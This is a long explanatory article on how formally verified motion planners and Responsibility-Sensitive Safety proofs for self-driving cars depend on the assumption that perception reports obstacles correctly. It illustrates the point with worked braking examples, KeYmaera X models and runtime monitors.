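# Formally verified motion planners and driving safety models that assume correct perception

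## What a driving safety proof proves, and what it takes as given

A formally verified motion planner is vehicle-control software with a mathematical proof of a safety property, usually that the vehicle never runs into an obstacle. A driving safety model is a set of rules about distances and braking, with a proof that a car that follows them will not cause a crash. The best-known model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

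Proofs of both kinds assume an accurate list of the objects around the car, with their positions and speeds. A separate perception system produces that list from camera images and other sensor data. It makes mistakes, so the car can still hit someone even if the proofs are sound.

### One braking decision

Engineers commonly divide a self-driving car's operation into sensing, planning and acting. This division is among the oldest in robotics, according to Stanford lecture notes on robot architectures. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead in its lane.

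Cameras record pixels, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes. Perception software turns this data into an object list, with one entry for each road user or obstacle that it registers as present. According to the Autoware Foundation's documentation, each entry in Autoware, an open-source driving platform, contains an estimated probability that the object exists, a class (such as "pedestrian") with a confidence level, a position, speed and acceleration, predicted paths, and a shape.

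The planner takes the list and computes a trajectory, a series of points for the car to reach, each with a speed. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) defines a planner as a function that maps a set of objects to an action using the objects' states. Under that definition, the pedestrian can influence the car only through the list.

Many designs then add a safety check. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview*, the guide to an open-source RSS library, describes a "doer-checker" design in which the planner proposes an action and the RSS module checks whether it would bring the car too close to any object. If it would, the module returns limits on acceleration that override the planner. For example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needs 14 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. A simple check would let the car hold its speed only while the gap is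 at least those 14 metres plus the distance it covers before the next check, and would make it brake otherwise. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, puts a comparable layer between the planner and the controller. Its only inputs are the planned trajectories and the detected obstacles.

Finally the controller converts the approved motion into steering and braking commands, the car slows, and the cycle starts again with fresh sensor data.

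A typical collision-avoidance proof covers the middle of this chain and leaves the beginning out:

| Step | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| Sensors and perception produce the object list | No. The list is an input |
| The planner proposes a trajectory | It does not have to. The check limits whatever the planner proposes |
| The safety check compares gaps with stopping distances | Yes |
| The controller and brakes carry out the command | In part. The proof assumes a minimum braking rate |
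| The car and the other road users move | Yes, as equations with bounds on speed or acceleration |

Some proofs cover the controller that follows the planned trajectory. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a model of Autoware's controller keeps the car close to its planned trajectory. Ishii then compared the model with simulated drives of the actual software, in which the car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target points. But if the planned trajectory runs through a pedestrian, a car that follows it accurately will hit the pedestrian.

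Code can also implement only part of the theory behind it. RSS has five rules, and Intel's guide lists two as not yet implemented: being cautious where visibility is limited, and avoiding a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another.

The three-stage picture is a little dated. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, trains the components of its driving model jointly, and they pass learned numerical representations to each other. But the model also outputs explicit objects, which allow safety checks while the car is driving, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. Neither post offers a mathematical proof, but they show that large learned models can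 still produce the object list that an RSS-style proof needs. A pure end-to-end design, where one neural network turns pixels directly into steering commands, need not produce such a list, and *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) calls formal verification of such systems under realistic disturbances "largely unexplored".

### Why anyone wants a proof

Road testing is the usual way to find out whether a car is safe, but serious crashes are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They prove that if an event has probability p per trial, then 1/p independent trials will pass without the event occurring with probability at least e⁻², or about 14 percent. (For rare events the true figure is nearer 37 percent.) So a car as dangerous as a human driver has a good chance of getting through a million hours, some 30 million miles,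 without a fatality. The researchers calculate that to support a claim of a fatality rate a thousand times lower than the human one, a company would have to drive around 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

Waymo has now driven 200 million driverless miles, which is well past the smaller number but less than one percent of the larger one. Waymo itself stresses that its software changed over those miles. A second difficulty, which more miles do not remove, is the variety of traffic situations. Pek and colleagues count 10⁸² distinct situations, too many to test, for ten other road users and five lanes when each variable can take only 20 values.

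Formal verification starts with a model, a precise description of the control program, how the car moves and what the surrounding world may do. Researchers state a property that the model should have, then prove that every possible behaviour of the model has it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this for a family of robot controllers in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. Their model uses letters instead of specific numbers for top speed and braking power, so one proof holds for every robot and every obstacle that respects the bounds, including cases that no test driver would think to try.

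As Mitsch and colleagues put it, testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. A proof can show that the model has no bugs, but not that the model is realistic. A field test runs a real robot with real sensors in a real environment, so the two methods miss different problems.

### A theorem that stays true while the car hits someone

The braking example is simple enough to prove in full. Let v be the car's speed, b its braking rate, T the length of one control cycle, and g the gap to the nearest obstacle on the object list. Obstacles stand still. The car follows one rule: it may hold its speed for the next cycle only if

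g > vT + v²/(2b),

and otherwise it brakes at rate b. The term v²/(2b) is the distance the car needs to stop.

Suppose the gap is larger than the stopping distance at the start of a cycle. If the car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by vT, and the rule guarantees that more than the stopping distance, v²/(2b), remains. If the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the gap stays larger. Either way, the car still has room to stop when the next cycle begins. The gap therefore never reaches zero, and the car stops before reaching any obstacle on its list.

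With the earlier numbers and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the threshold is 15.4 metres. The car holds its speed when the pedestrian is 20, 18.6, 17.2 and 15.8 metres away. At 14.4 metres it brakes, and it stops 40 centimetres short of the pedestrian.

If the pedestrian is missing from the list, perhaps because glare on the lens hid them or the software classed them as part of a parked van, the rule finds no obstacle. The car holds its speed and hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h. If perception detects the pedestrian when they are 8 metres away, the car brakes at once but still hits them at about 33 km/h. Neither collision reveals an error in the proof, because the theorem guarantees only that the car can stop for obstacles on the list.

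One can rewrite the theorem to cover real obstacles: "if every obstacle is on the list at its true position, the car hits none of them." This version is also true, but it gives no guarantee for the pedestrian, because its premise was false when it mattered. A safety proof is a conditional guarantee of the form "if these assumptions hold, no collision of this kind occurs." The perception assumption is the premise that the object list matches the world, either exactly or within a stated error.

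Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out the general logic. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is a fact about a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a claim about a real system in its real surroundings. The inference runs:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold for this system, here) ⇒ (the real system has the property).

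A theorem prover can establish that safety follows from a set of assumptions, but whether those assumptions hold is an empirical question. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on control, verification and runtime checking of physical systems. They found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified, which makes them hard to test.

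Some papers state their assumptions about perception explicitly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first analyze driving decisions under a "utopic sensing state" that represents the world faithfully, and take up sensing errors later. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) has a numbered assumption that there exists a perfect pairing of perception and controller that keeps the system safe, and notes that controller designers commonly assume perception is at least eventually correct. Pek and colleagues' central theorem is that a trajectory is collision-free "with respect to a set of obstacles", and that set comes from detection. Their method allows for uncertainty in the measured positions and speeds, which helps when perception has placed an obstacle slightly wrong but not when it has failed to detect one.

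Intel's *Design for Security* describes the same division of labour in code. The RSS library checks that its input is internally consistent and within permitted ranges, while the calling software is responsible for the integrity of the data. A well-formed list of objects with one pedestrian missing would pass those checks.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on proposals to prove AI systems safe relative to a model of the world, makes a broader version of this complaint. It objects that such proofs only shift the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. For driving, this seems half right. The proof does show that the braking rule has no gaps, which is useful because people get such rules wrong. It doesn't show that perception is correct, but that can at least be investigated separately.

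### Four ways for the list to be wrong

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sort perception errors into four kinds. A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that is absent from the list, like the pedestrian above. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that if perception does not detect the vehicle ahead, nobody can guarantee that the car will obey the RSS rule against hitting it from behind. A ghost object, or false positive, is a listed object that does not exist. A car that brakes hard for a ghost on a fast road may be struck by the one following it.

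In the third kind, wrong measurement, the object is on the list with the wrong position or speed. In the paper's example, a car is travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. A sideways error of 5 metres, under 3.5 percent of the distance, can determine whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's lane or at the roadside. The car must start braking firmly only if the vehicle appears to be in its lane. In the fourth kind, wrong meaning, perception detects the object but misinterprets it, for example by taking a red traffic light for a green one.

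Some perception errors are harmless. In the braking example, the pedestrian could be missing from the list for the first 0.4 seconds without changing the outcome, because the car would have held its speed until then anyway. Safety depends on whether the error hides a danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define a safety-critical miss, a term not tied to any one of the four kinds of error, as a dangerous situation that the perception system reports as not dangerous. The cause is usually a missed object, but a large enough measurement error can have the same effect.

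### Collisions, and collisions the car caused

So far the property has been "no collision", which a car cannot guarantee in moving traffic. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other vehicles close on every side, cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car forbidden from ever being in that position would have to stay in the parking lot. RSS guarantees a weaker property, that the car will never cause a collision. They define a car as responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response, which is the braking or steering that the model prescribes once a distance is no longer safe.

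Definitions of safety differ between proofs. Mitsch and colleagues blame the robot for every collision with a stationary obstacle. For moving obstacles, their basic requirement, "passive safety", is only that the robot be at a standstill if a collision happens. They point out that a robot could meet this weak requirement by stopping right in front of something that has no room to brake, so they also prove a stricter version in which the robot leaves others that room. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* uses "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

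These definitions permit some collisions even when the object list has no errors. RSS allows a car with a green light to pass a waiting pedestrian at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is already too close to stop, the car may hit them and bear no responsibility under the model, although a crash database will still record the collision.

A car can still be to blame for an accident if its perception fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list sensing mistakes, hardware failures and software bugs among the ways a car with a provably safe driving policy can cause an accident. Mobileye's published safety methodology therefore aims for zero failures in driving policy, the part that RSS governs, and for a mean time between perception failures that is finite but as long as the company can make it.

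If a car has a perfect planner but imperfect perception, its crash rate depends largely on perception. Suppose that over some long stretch of driving, an unproved planner would cause one crash and perception errors would cause nine. Replacing that planner with one that has a flawless proof would reduce the total from ten crashes to nine. If the planner would instead cause nine crashes and perception errors one, the same proof would reduce the total from ten to one. We can't tell from the proof alone which case we are in. If the perception assumption fails more often than the planner would have, we can learn little about the crash rate from the proof.

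## Collision-avoidance proofs in KeYmaera X and other provers

The braking proof above is short because the car drives straight at a constant speed and the obstacles stand still. Once the car can accelerate and steer and the obstacles can move, the algebra becomes long and easy to get wrong. Researchers therefore use theorem provers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Several groups have used KeYmaera X, a prover for software that controls physical motion, or its predecessor KeYmaera, to prove that cars and robots avoid collisions.

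### A car written as a program

KeYmaera X works with differential dynamic logic (dL). In dL, a researcher describes the car and its surroundings as a hybrid program, which combines the instant decisions of software with continuous motion. Hybrid programs have seven kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | Gives x the value of e | Set the acceleration to full braking |
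| `x := *` | Gives x any value at all | Another driver picks an acceleration |
| `?P` | Continues if P is true, otherwise discards the run | Go on only if the gap is large enough |
| `α; β` | Runs α, then β | Decide, then move |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β | Brake or accelerate |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times | One control cycle after another |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | Changes x along a differential equation for as long as Q stays true | The car moves, but never backwards |

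The statement `x := *` assigns `x` any value, so a proof has to hold for all of them. A test can then narrow the range. For example, `a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)` allows any acceleration between full braking and full throttle, so one proof covers every controller that stays within those limits. A run that fails a test is dropped from the model rather than counted as a crash, so the proof doesn't have to account for it.

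If α is a hybrid program, the formula [α]S means that S is true after every run of α. The formula ⟨α⟩S means that at least one run leads to S. A safety theorem in dL has the form

assumptions → [program] no collision.

The program is usually a loop that can end after any number of cycles, and the motion inside each cycle can end at any instant. A property that holds after every run therefore holds at every moment of a trip of any length.

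### A stopping controller and its loop invariant

The program below is a one-dimensional version of the first model by Mitsch and colleagues. The car is at position x with speed v, and an obstacle is at position o. The car can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and it makes a new decision at least once every T seconds.

```
( ( (a := −b) ∪ (?safe; a := A) );
  t := 0;
  { x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )*
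```

The car may always brake. It may accelerate only if it passes the test *safe*, which is

o − x > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

The theorem is that if the gap o − x is larger than the stopping distance v²/(2b) at the start, then x < o after every run.

Nobody can check an unlimited number of cycles one at a time. Instead, the researcher supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is o − x > v²/(2b), which means that the car still has room to stop. The proof has three parts:

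1. The invariant holds at the start, because the theorem assumes it.
2. Every cycle preserves it. If the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink equally, as before. If it accelerates for t seconds, it covers vt + At²/2 metres, and its stopping distance grows by A/b times that. The car therefore needs a gap of more than v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt) when it starts to accelerate. The test guarantees this for every t up to T.
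3. The invariant rules out a collision, because a stopping distance is never negative and so the gap is always positive.

In the factor A/b + 1, the 1 accounts for the distance the car covers while accelerating, and A/b accounts for the extra distance it will later need to brake away the speed it gained. For the car in the earlier example (travelling at 14 m/s, braking at 7 m/s², with a cycle of 0.1 seconds), the threshold is 15.8 metres if it accelerates at 2 m/s², compared with 15.4 metres if it holds its speed.

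### Four definitions of a safe robot

The robots that Mitsch and colleagues model drive along arcs in two dimensions, and from the second model on, the obstacles can move too. The researchers prove a separate theorem for each of four definitions of safety:

| Definition | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
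| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while it is itself moving | They never exceed a known speed V |
| Passive friendly safety | As for passive safety, and when it stops it leaves obstacles enough room to stop too | They have a known top speed, minimum braking rate and maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | It keeps clear of obstacles that it could see when it chose its path, and can stop before it leaves the area it could see | They never exceed V, and those outside its field of view keep out of its way |

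For passive safety, the robot may accelerate only if its distance to every obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V)).

The terms are as follows:

- v²/(2b) is the robot's own braking distance.
- V·v/b is how far an obstacle can approach in the meantime. Braking takes v/b seconds, and the obstacle may come straight at the robot at speed V the whole time.
- (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) is the allowance for one cycle of acceleration, as in the stopping controller.
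- (A/b + 1)·TV is how far the obstacle can approach during that cycle and during the extra braking time that it makes necessary.

If the obstacle in the car example is a pedestrian who might walk towards the car at 2 metres per second, these terms come to 14, 4, 1.8 and 0.3 metres, or 20.1 in total. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead would be slightly too close for the car to accelerate. The condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes full acceleration. Mitsch and colleagues prove a refined version that uses the acceleration the robot actually chooses, so the robot can slow down gently instead of braking fully.

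Passive friendly safety adds terms for the obstacle's braking distance and the distance it covers before it reacts. Its theorem also needs a ⟨α⟩ formula to express that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time. A robot that never moves would satisfy all four definitions, so Mitsch and colleagues also use ⟨α⟩ formulas to prove that their safe robots can reach a destination and get through an intersection.

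Passive orientation safety is the only one of the four that accounts for the robot not seeing everything. It assumes that the robot sees whatever lies within a certain angle of its heading and nothing outside it. The paper's example of a hidden obstacle is one that comes from behind or from the side. This definition is a poor fit for a pedestrian who stands in plain view but whom the software fails to detect. If the pedestrian counts as visible, the robot has not made the distance check that the theorem relies on, and if they count as invisible, the theorem permits the collision.

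### The line that reads the obstacle's position

In the static and passive models, the branch of the controller that lets the robot accelerate ends with

`p_o := (*, *); ?(curve ∧ safe)`

The assignment picks an arbitrary obstacle position p_o. The test then lets the robot proceed only if its steering is consistent with the arc it has chosen and it is far enough from p_o. Since p_o could be the position of any obstacle, including the nearest one, a single variable can represent all of them.

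The definition of a collision uses the same variable, p_o. The robot is safe if its distance from p_o is greater than zero. So p_o is both the position that the controller reads and the position of the physical obstacle, and the model cannot represent a difference between them. This perception assumption is easy to overlook because the starting conditions of the static theorem don't involve a sensor. They require that the robot is at rest, its turning radius isn't zero, and its heading is a proper direction.

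The small program above does the same with o. To model a perception error, one must add a second variable for the measured position and state how far it may be from the true position, as Mitsch and colleagues do for the robot's measurement of its own location.

### The RSS rules for a single lane

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) applies the same method to RSS. It models two cars in one lane. While the distance between them is safe by the RSS formula, each car may accelerate or brake at any rate within its limits. Otherwise, the cars must make the proper response. If both are travelling in the same direction, the rear car must brake at no less than a minimum rate, and the front car need only stay within its braking limit. If they are travelling towards each other, both must brake.

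KeYmaera X confirmed that the cars never collide in either case. For cars travelling in the same direction, the loop invariant requires that the rear car would stop behind the front car even if the rear car braked at the minimum rate and the front car braked as hard as it could.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distances are minimal. If the cars start even slightly closer together than the safe distance, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. RSS distances can feel long to a driver, but a company can shorten them only by assuming more favourable conditions, such as a shorter response time or a front car that brakes less hard.

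The proofs do not cover sideways motion, which Strauss and Mitsch left to future work. The longitudinal proofs rely on the fact that a car must stop before it can change from driving forwards to reversing. A car can drift left and then right without stopping, so the proofs do not easily extend to sideways motion. This work therefore has no machine-checked proof of RSS's rules for lateral distance, which apply when one car moves into another's lane. As with the robots, each car in the model has one position and one speed, which the controller knows exactly.

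### How a faulty controller gets a valid proof

Yuvaraj Selvaraj, of Chalmers University of Technology and the driving-software company Zenseact, and Martin Fabian, also of Chalmers, have worked with colleagues on dL proofs for automated driving. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) models a feature that drives within its lane at up to 100 km/h. In its doer-checker design, a safety controller can override the acceleration that an ordinary controller requests, and only the safety controller needs a proof.

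That controller receives a critical position and a critical speed from another part of the software. For a red light, for example, the critical position is the stop line and the critical speed is zero. The controller must keep the car from exceeding the critical speed at or beyond the critical position. The researchers proved this for five designs and found that small changes in the decision rule created dangerous edge cases. The proofs do not cover whether the critical position is correct.

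A proof can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) constructed a plainly unsafe controller and verified it in KeYmaera X. The controller checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle during the next cycle and ignores the distance the car will need to stop after that.

In their example, the car is at rest one metre from an obstacle, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and has a control cycle of one second. At full acceleration it would cover exactly one metre in a cycle, so the controller allows it to accelerate. It accelerates at 1.8 m/s², and after one second it has covered 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 m/s. If it then brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 metres to stop, but the obstacle is only 0.1 metres away.

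The model hides this crash because of how it describes perception:

`x_c := *; ?(x_c − x ≥ v²/(2b))`

In every cycle, perception reports an obstacle position x_c, which can be any position that leaves the car room to stop. This condition excludes obstacles that appear right in front of a moving car, which no controller could avoid. But it also excludes the run in which an obstacle at one metre stays there, because after one second that position no longer leaves room to stop. In all the remaining runs, the obstacle has jumped to at least 1.44 metres. The theorem is true, but only because the model leaves out the runs in which the obstacle stays in the car's way.

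Selvaraj and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. The loop invariant must be strong enough that, in every state it allows, the obstacle may also stay where it is. For this model, the invariant must keep the gap at least as large as the stopping distance, like the one for the stopping controller. The faulty controller then fails the proof, but it passes once its test also includes the braking distance.

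Another mistake is to assume so much that the car is safe whatever the controller does. The researchers' second faulty model assumes that the ordinary controller never commands an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance in one cycle. Together with the assumption about obstacles, this is enough to prevent a collision. One can detect the mistake by deleting the safety controller from the program and checking whether the theorem still holds. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no runs are left and every safety claim is vacuously true.

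The corrected model still makes the assumption about perception, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In the earlier example, the car needed 14 metres to stop, but the perception system detected the pedestrian 8 metres away. That situation fails the test, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Proofs that compute where the car could go

A dL proof yields one formula for all speeds and distances. Reachability analysis instead takes a particular situation and computes the set of all positions a vehicle could reach, allowing for uncertainty about its starting state and motion. A plan is safe if this set does not overlap any obstacle. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues found in their 2022 survey, *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, that most safety guarantees for the motion of automated vehicles come from formal methods, particularly reachability analysis.

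In *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, to prove the correctness of a planner that strings together short manoeuvres such as "turn left" and "go straight". The planner computes the reachable set of each manoeuvre. It accepts a sequence only if every reachable set avoids the obstacles and the road edges, and the car ends each manoeuvre in a state from which it can begin the next.

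Their proof also covers rounding errors. KeYmaera X reasons about exact real numbers, but a car's computer rounds them. The Isabelle planner calculates with sets that are large enough to contain the true value in spite of rounding. (A separate tool called VeriPhy deals with the same problem for KeYmaera X.)

In Rizaldi and colleagues' example, a car travels at about 20 metres per second on a two-lane road, and a rectangle 16 metres long and 4 metres wide blocks its way 50 metres ahead. The planner returned a sequence of five one-second manoeuvres that takes the car around the rectangle to its goal: left, right, straight, right, straight. The researchers state that the planner's correctness depends only on whether the models of the car and its environment are valid.

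In *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods*, Schürmann, Heß and colleagues use a simple vehicle model and add a margin of uncertainty, which they size by comparing the model with the vehicle's real behaviour. In their example, the obstacle is a rectangle with no such margin. They specify its position and size, and the planner treats both as exact.

Matthias Althoff, who co-wrote both of these papers, also worked with Pek and Koschi to develop checks that run while the car is driving. The checks compute where each detected road user could go and approve a trajectory only if the car stays clear of all those places. They are more flexible than a fixed formula because they adapt to the actual road and traffic, but they still can't protect a road user whom perception fails to detect.

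In *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller*, Karimi, Goyal and Duggirala (2021) write that standard reachability methods can show that a car will finish a lap without a collision, given a map, accurate sensors, noise-free localization and an accurate model of the car. Their own racing car uses no map. It steers toward points midway between the track walls in its latest lidar scan. They prove that the scan gives the same midline near the car as a full map would, provided that the lidar's range is long enough for the track and the car stays far enough from the walls.

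This brings the proof closer to the sensor than an object list does, but the proof still assumes that every wall within range and line of sight is detected. The researchers did not model measurement errors in their simulations. They did run a small physical car, with real sensor noise, around a track with cardboard walls and through an office with chairs and tables. The car completed a lap of each without hitting anything, which is an encouraging test result but not part of the proof.

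### Monitors that check whether the proof applies

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for turning a verified model into a runtime monitor, which is a formula that the car's computer can evaluate while driving. The monitor checks whether the real car still behaves as the model allows.

The formula compares values before and after a step. For the stopping controller above, let a⁺ be the acceleration that the real software has just chosen. The monitor accepts the choice if a⁺ = −b, or if a⁺ = A and the gap passes the test *safe*. Otherwise, the proof does not cover the choice, and a simple fallback such as full braking takes over. The monitor can be built without knowing how the software works. Strauss and Mitsch tested such a monitor in simulation with a rear car whose controller broke the RSS rules. The monitor raised an alarm in time for the proper response to prevent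 the collision.

This lets dL proofs apply to software too complicated to verify directly. Autoware's trajectory-following code, for example, uses trigonometric functions that are difficult for KeYmaera X. Ishii's proof therefore covers a simpler model, in which the controller may choose any curve and acceleration within limits, and monitoring links that model to the real code. The model contains only the car and a target point, with no obstacles.

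Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a neural network that drives on a simulated highway. They first proved a set of rules for a car with one other car ahead or behind in the same lane. The proof holds for trips of any length and allows the car's reaction time and braking power to vary within bounds. They then derived a monitor and had a program search every state that the invariant allows for a decision that the monitor would reject, rather than using the monitor to check the network's decisions during a drive. If there were none, the network would be safe without a monitor on board.

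The search took 3.6 hours and showed that the network was not safe. The researchers report 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting, including one that the car could have avoided by braking. The work also exposed an error unrelated to the network. In the written specification, the "brake" command slows the car down, but in the simulator's standard configuration it lowers a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15, so a proof based on the specification would not have applied to it.

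ModelPlex can also monitor the surroundings by checking whether other objects' movements since the last cycle are possible under the model. Prebet and colleagues wanted to use this kind of monitor to decide when their safety rules applied, but the simulator departed from the model so often that the rules would have been switched off in most situations. They settled for a weaker check of whether the current positions and speeds satisfy the invariant.

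In all these cases, the monitor gets the positions and speeds of other road users from its inputs, which in a real car come from the object list. This limits which perception errors it can detect. Suppose the model limits pedestrians to 2 metres per second. If a pedestrian's listed position shifts three metres sideways in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 30 metres per second, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't distinguish a fast pedestrian from a measurement error, but the proof no longer applies in either case. If a pedestrian first appears on the list too close for the car to stop, the invariant is false and the monitor also raises an alarm, but this makes no difference because the car is already braking as hard as it can.

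If the pedestrian never appears on the list, the monitor raises no alarm, because it has no position to compare with an earlier one and no gap to compare with the stopping distance. It allows every acceleration up to the moment of impact. To detect the pedestrian, it would need information from another source.

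## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and its safe-distance proof

Every proof described so far depends on limits to what other road users may do, such as a top speed for pedestrians. RSS is an attempt to set those limits for ordinary traffic in a form that companies and regulators could agree on. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed it in 2017 with a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a rate too low for any company to confirm by logging miles. They took the figure from airbag standards and from aviation, where they give one in a billion as the probability that a wing will come off an aircraft in mid-air.

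They didn't think simulation could replace the missing miles, because checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car. Engineers might show that a simulator correctly predicts the crash rate of one driving policy, but the next version of the policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not reproduce their confusion.

### A formal duty of care

Under tort law, a driver must take reasonable care not to harm others. Courts decide what counts as reasonable, usually after an accident. Drivers could not drive if they prepared for the worst that everyone nearby could do, so they assume, for example, that the car ahead will not stop instantly. RSS expresses such assumptions as numbers.

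Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the model to agree with human judgement about fault and to let a car drive at a normal pace. They also wanted engineers to be able to verify that a car follows it. This is difficult because an action that looks harmless now can make a crash unavoidable later. The model formalizes five rules for a car:

1. It must not run into the car ahead of it.
2. It must leave others enough room when it moves into their lane.
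3. It must give up its right of way if insisting on it would cause a crash.
4. It must take extra care where it can't see far.
5. It must prevent any crash that it can prevent without causing a different one.

### The safe distance, term by term

The first rule leads to the formula for which RSS is best known. A rear car follows a front car in the same lane. In the worst case that the model allows, the front car suddenly brakes at the maximum rate b_max. The rear car takes the response time ρ to react, and until then it is accelerating at the maximum rate a. After that it brakes at b_min, the minimum rate that RSS requires of it. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the safe distance is

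d = v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 m/s²:

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | What the rear car covers at its original speed before it reacts | 10 m |
| aρ²/2 | What it covers in addition because it is accelerating | 0.25 m |
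| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) | Its braking distance from its new speed of 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| −v_f²/(2b_max) | The front car's braking distance, which adds to the room available | −25 m |
| d | Safe distance | 40.4 m |

At this speed, a car travels 40.4 metres in about two seconds, which is close to the "two-second rule" for human drivers that Mobileye compares the formula to.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, although they could in principle collide earlier. The proof rules this out by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster than the rear car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and if it is positive at both moments, the cars never collide.

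### Why the rear car never hits the front car

A safe distance at one moment doesn't guarantee a safe journey, so RSS also prescribes what the rear car must do when the distance becomes unsafe. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the distance is still unsafe, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

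The proof that this proper response works is by induction over time. Suppose the distance is safe now. The cars can't collide without first getting closer than the safe distance, so consider the moment when that happens. The rear car begins its proper response, and the safe distance is by definition large enough for it to stop behind the front car. Either the distance becomes safe again while it responds, and the argument restarts from there, or the rear car stops and waits until the distance is safe before it moves. No collision occurs in either case, and the argument can be repeated indefinitely, so the rear car never hits the front car. Strauss and Mitsch later confirmed this result in KeYmaera X.

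RSS treats each neighbouring car separately, derives a limit on the car's acceleration from each one, and applies the lowest limit. This works only because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a rule that would cause a conflict. If a car had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time.

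### Lane changes, junctions and pedestrians

For cars travelling towards each other, the safe distance is the total distance the two need to stop, about 131 metres with the numbers above. A similar formula for sideways distance assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts over from the next lane, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so both cars must stop moving sideways towards each other.

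If the drifting car keeps coming, the fifth rule requires the other car to brake or swerve out of the way, provided that this doesn't break its obligations to anyone else. The third rule works similarly at junctions. A green light gives a car priority, but it must still brake if another car is stuck in the junction and there is enough room to brake.

Pedestrians follow the same scheme with different numbers. In the paper's first example, a pedestrian is standing on a residential street. They may start walking in any direction, accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate. They would move 25 centimetres in each phase, so an approaching car must be able to stop outside a circle of radius 50 centimetres around them. In another example, a pedestrian is running at 10 km/h, and cars must not enter their path within about 15 metres. (The numbers from the first example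 would give only about 5 metres.)

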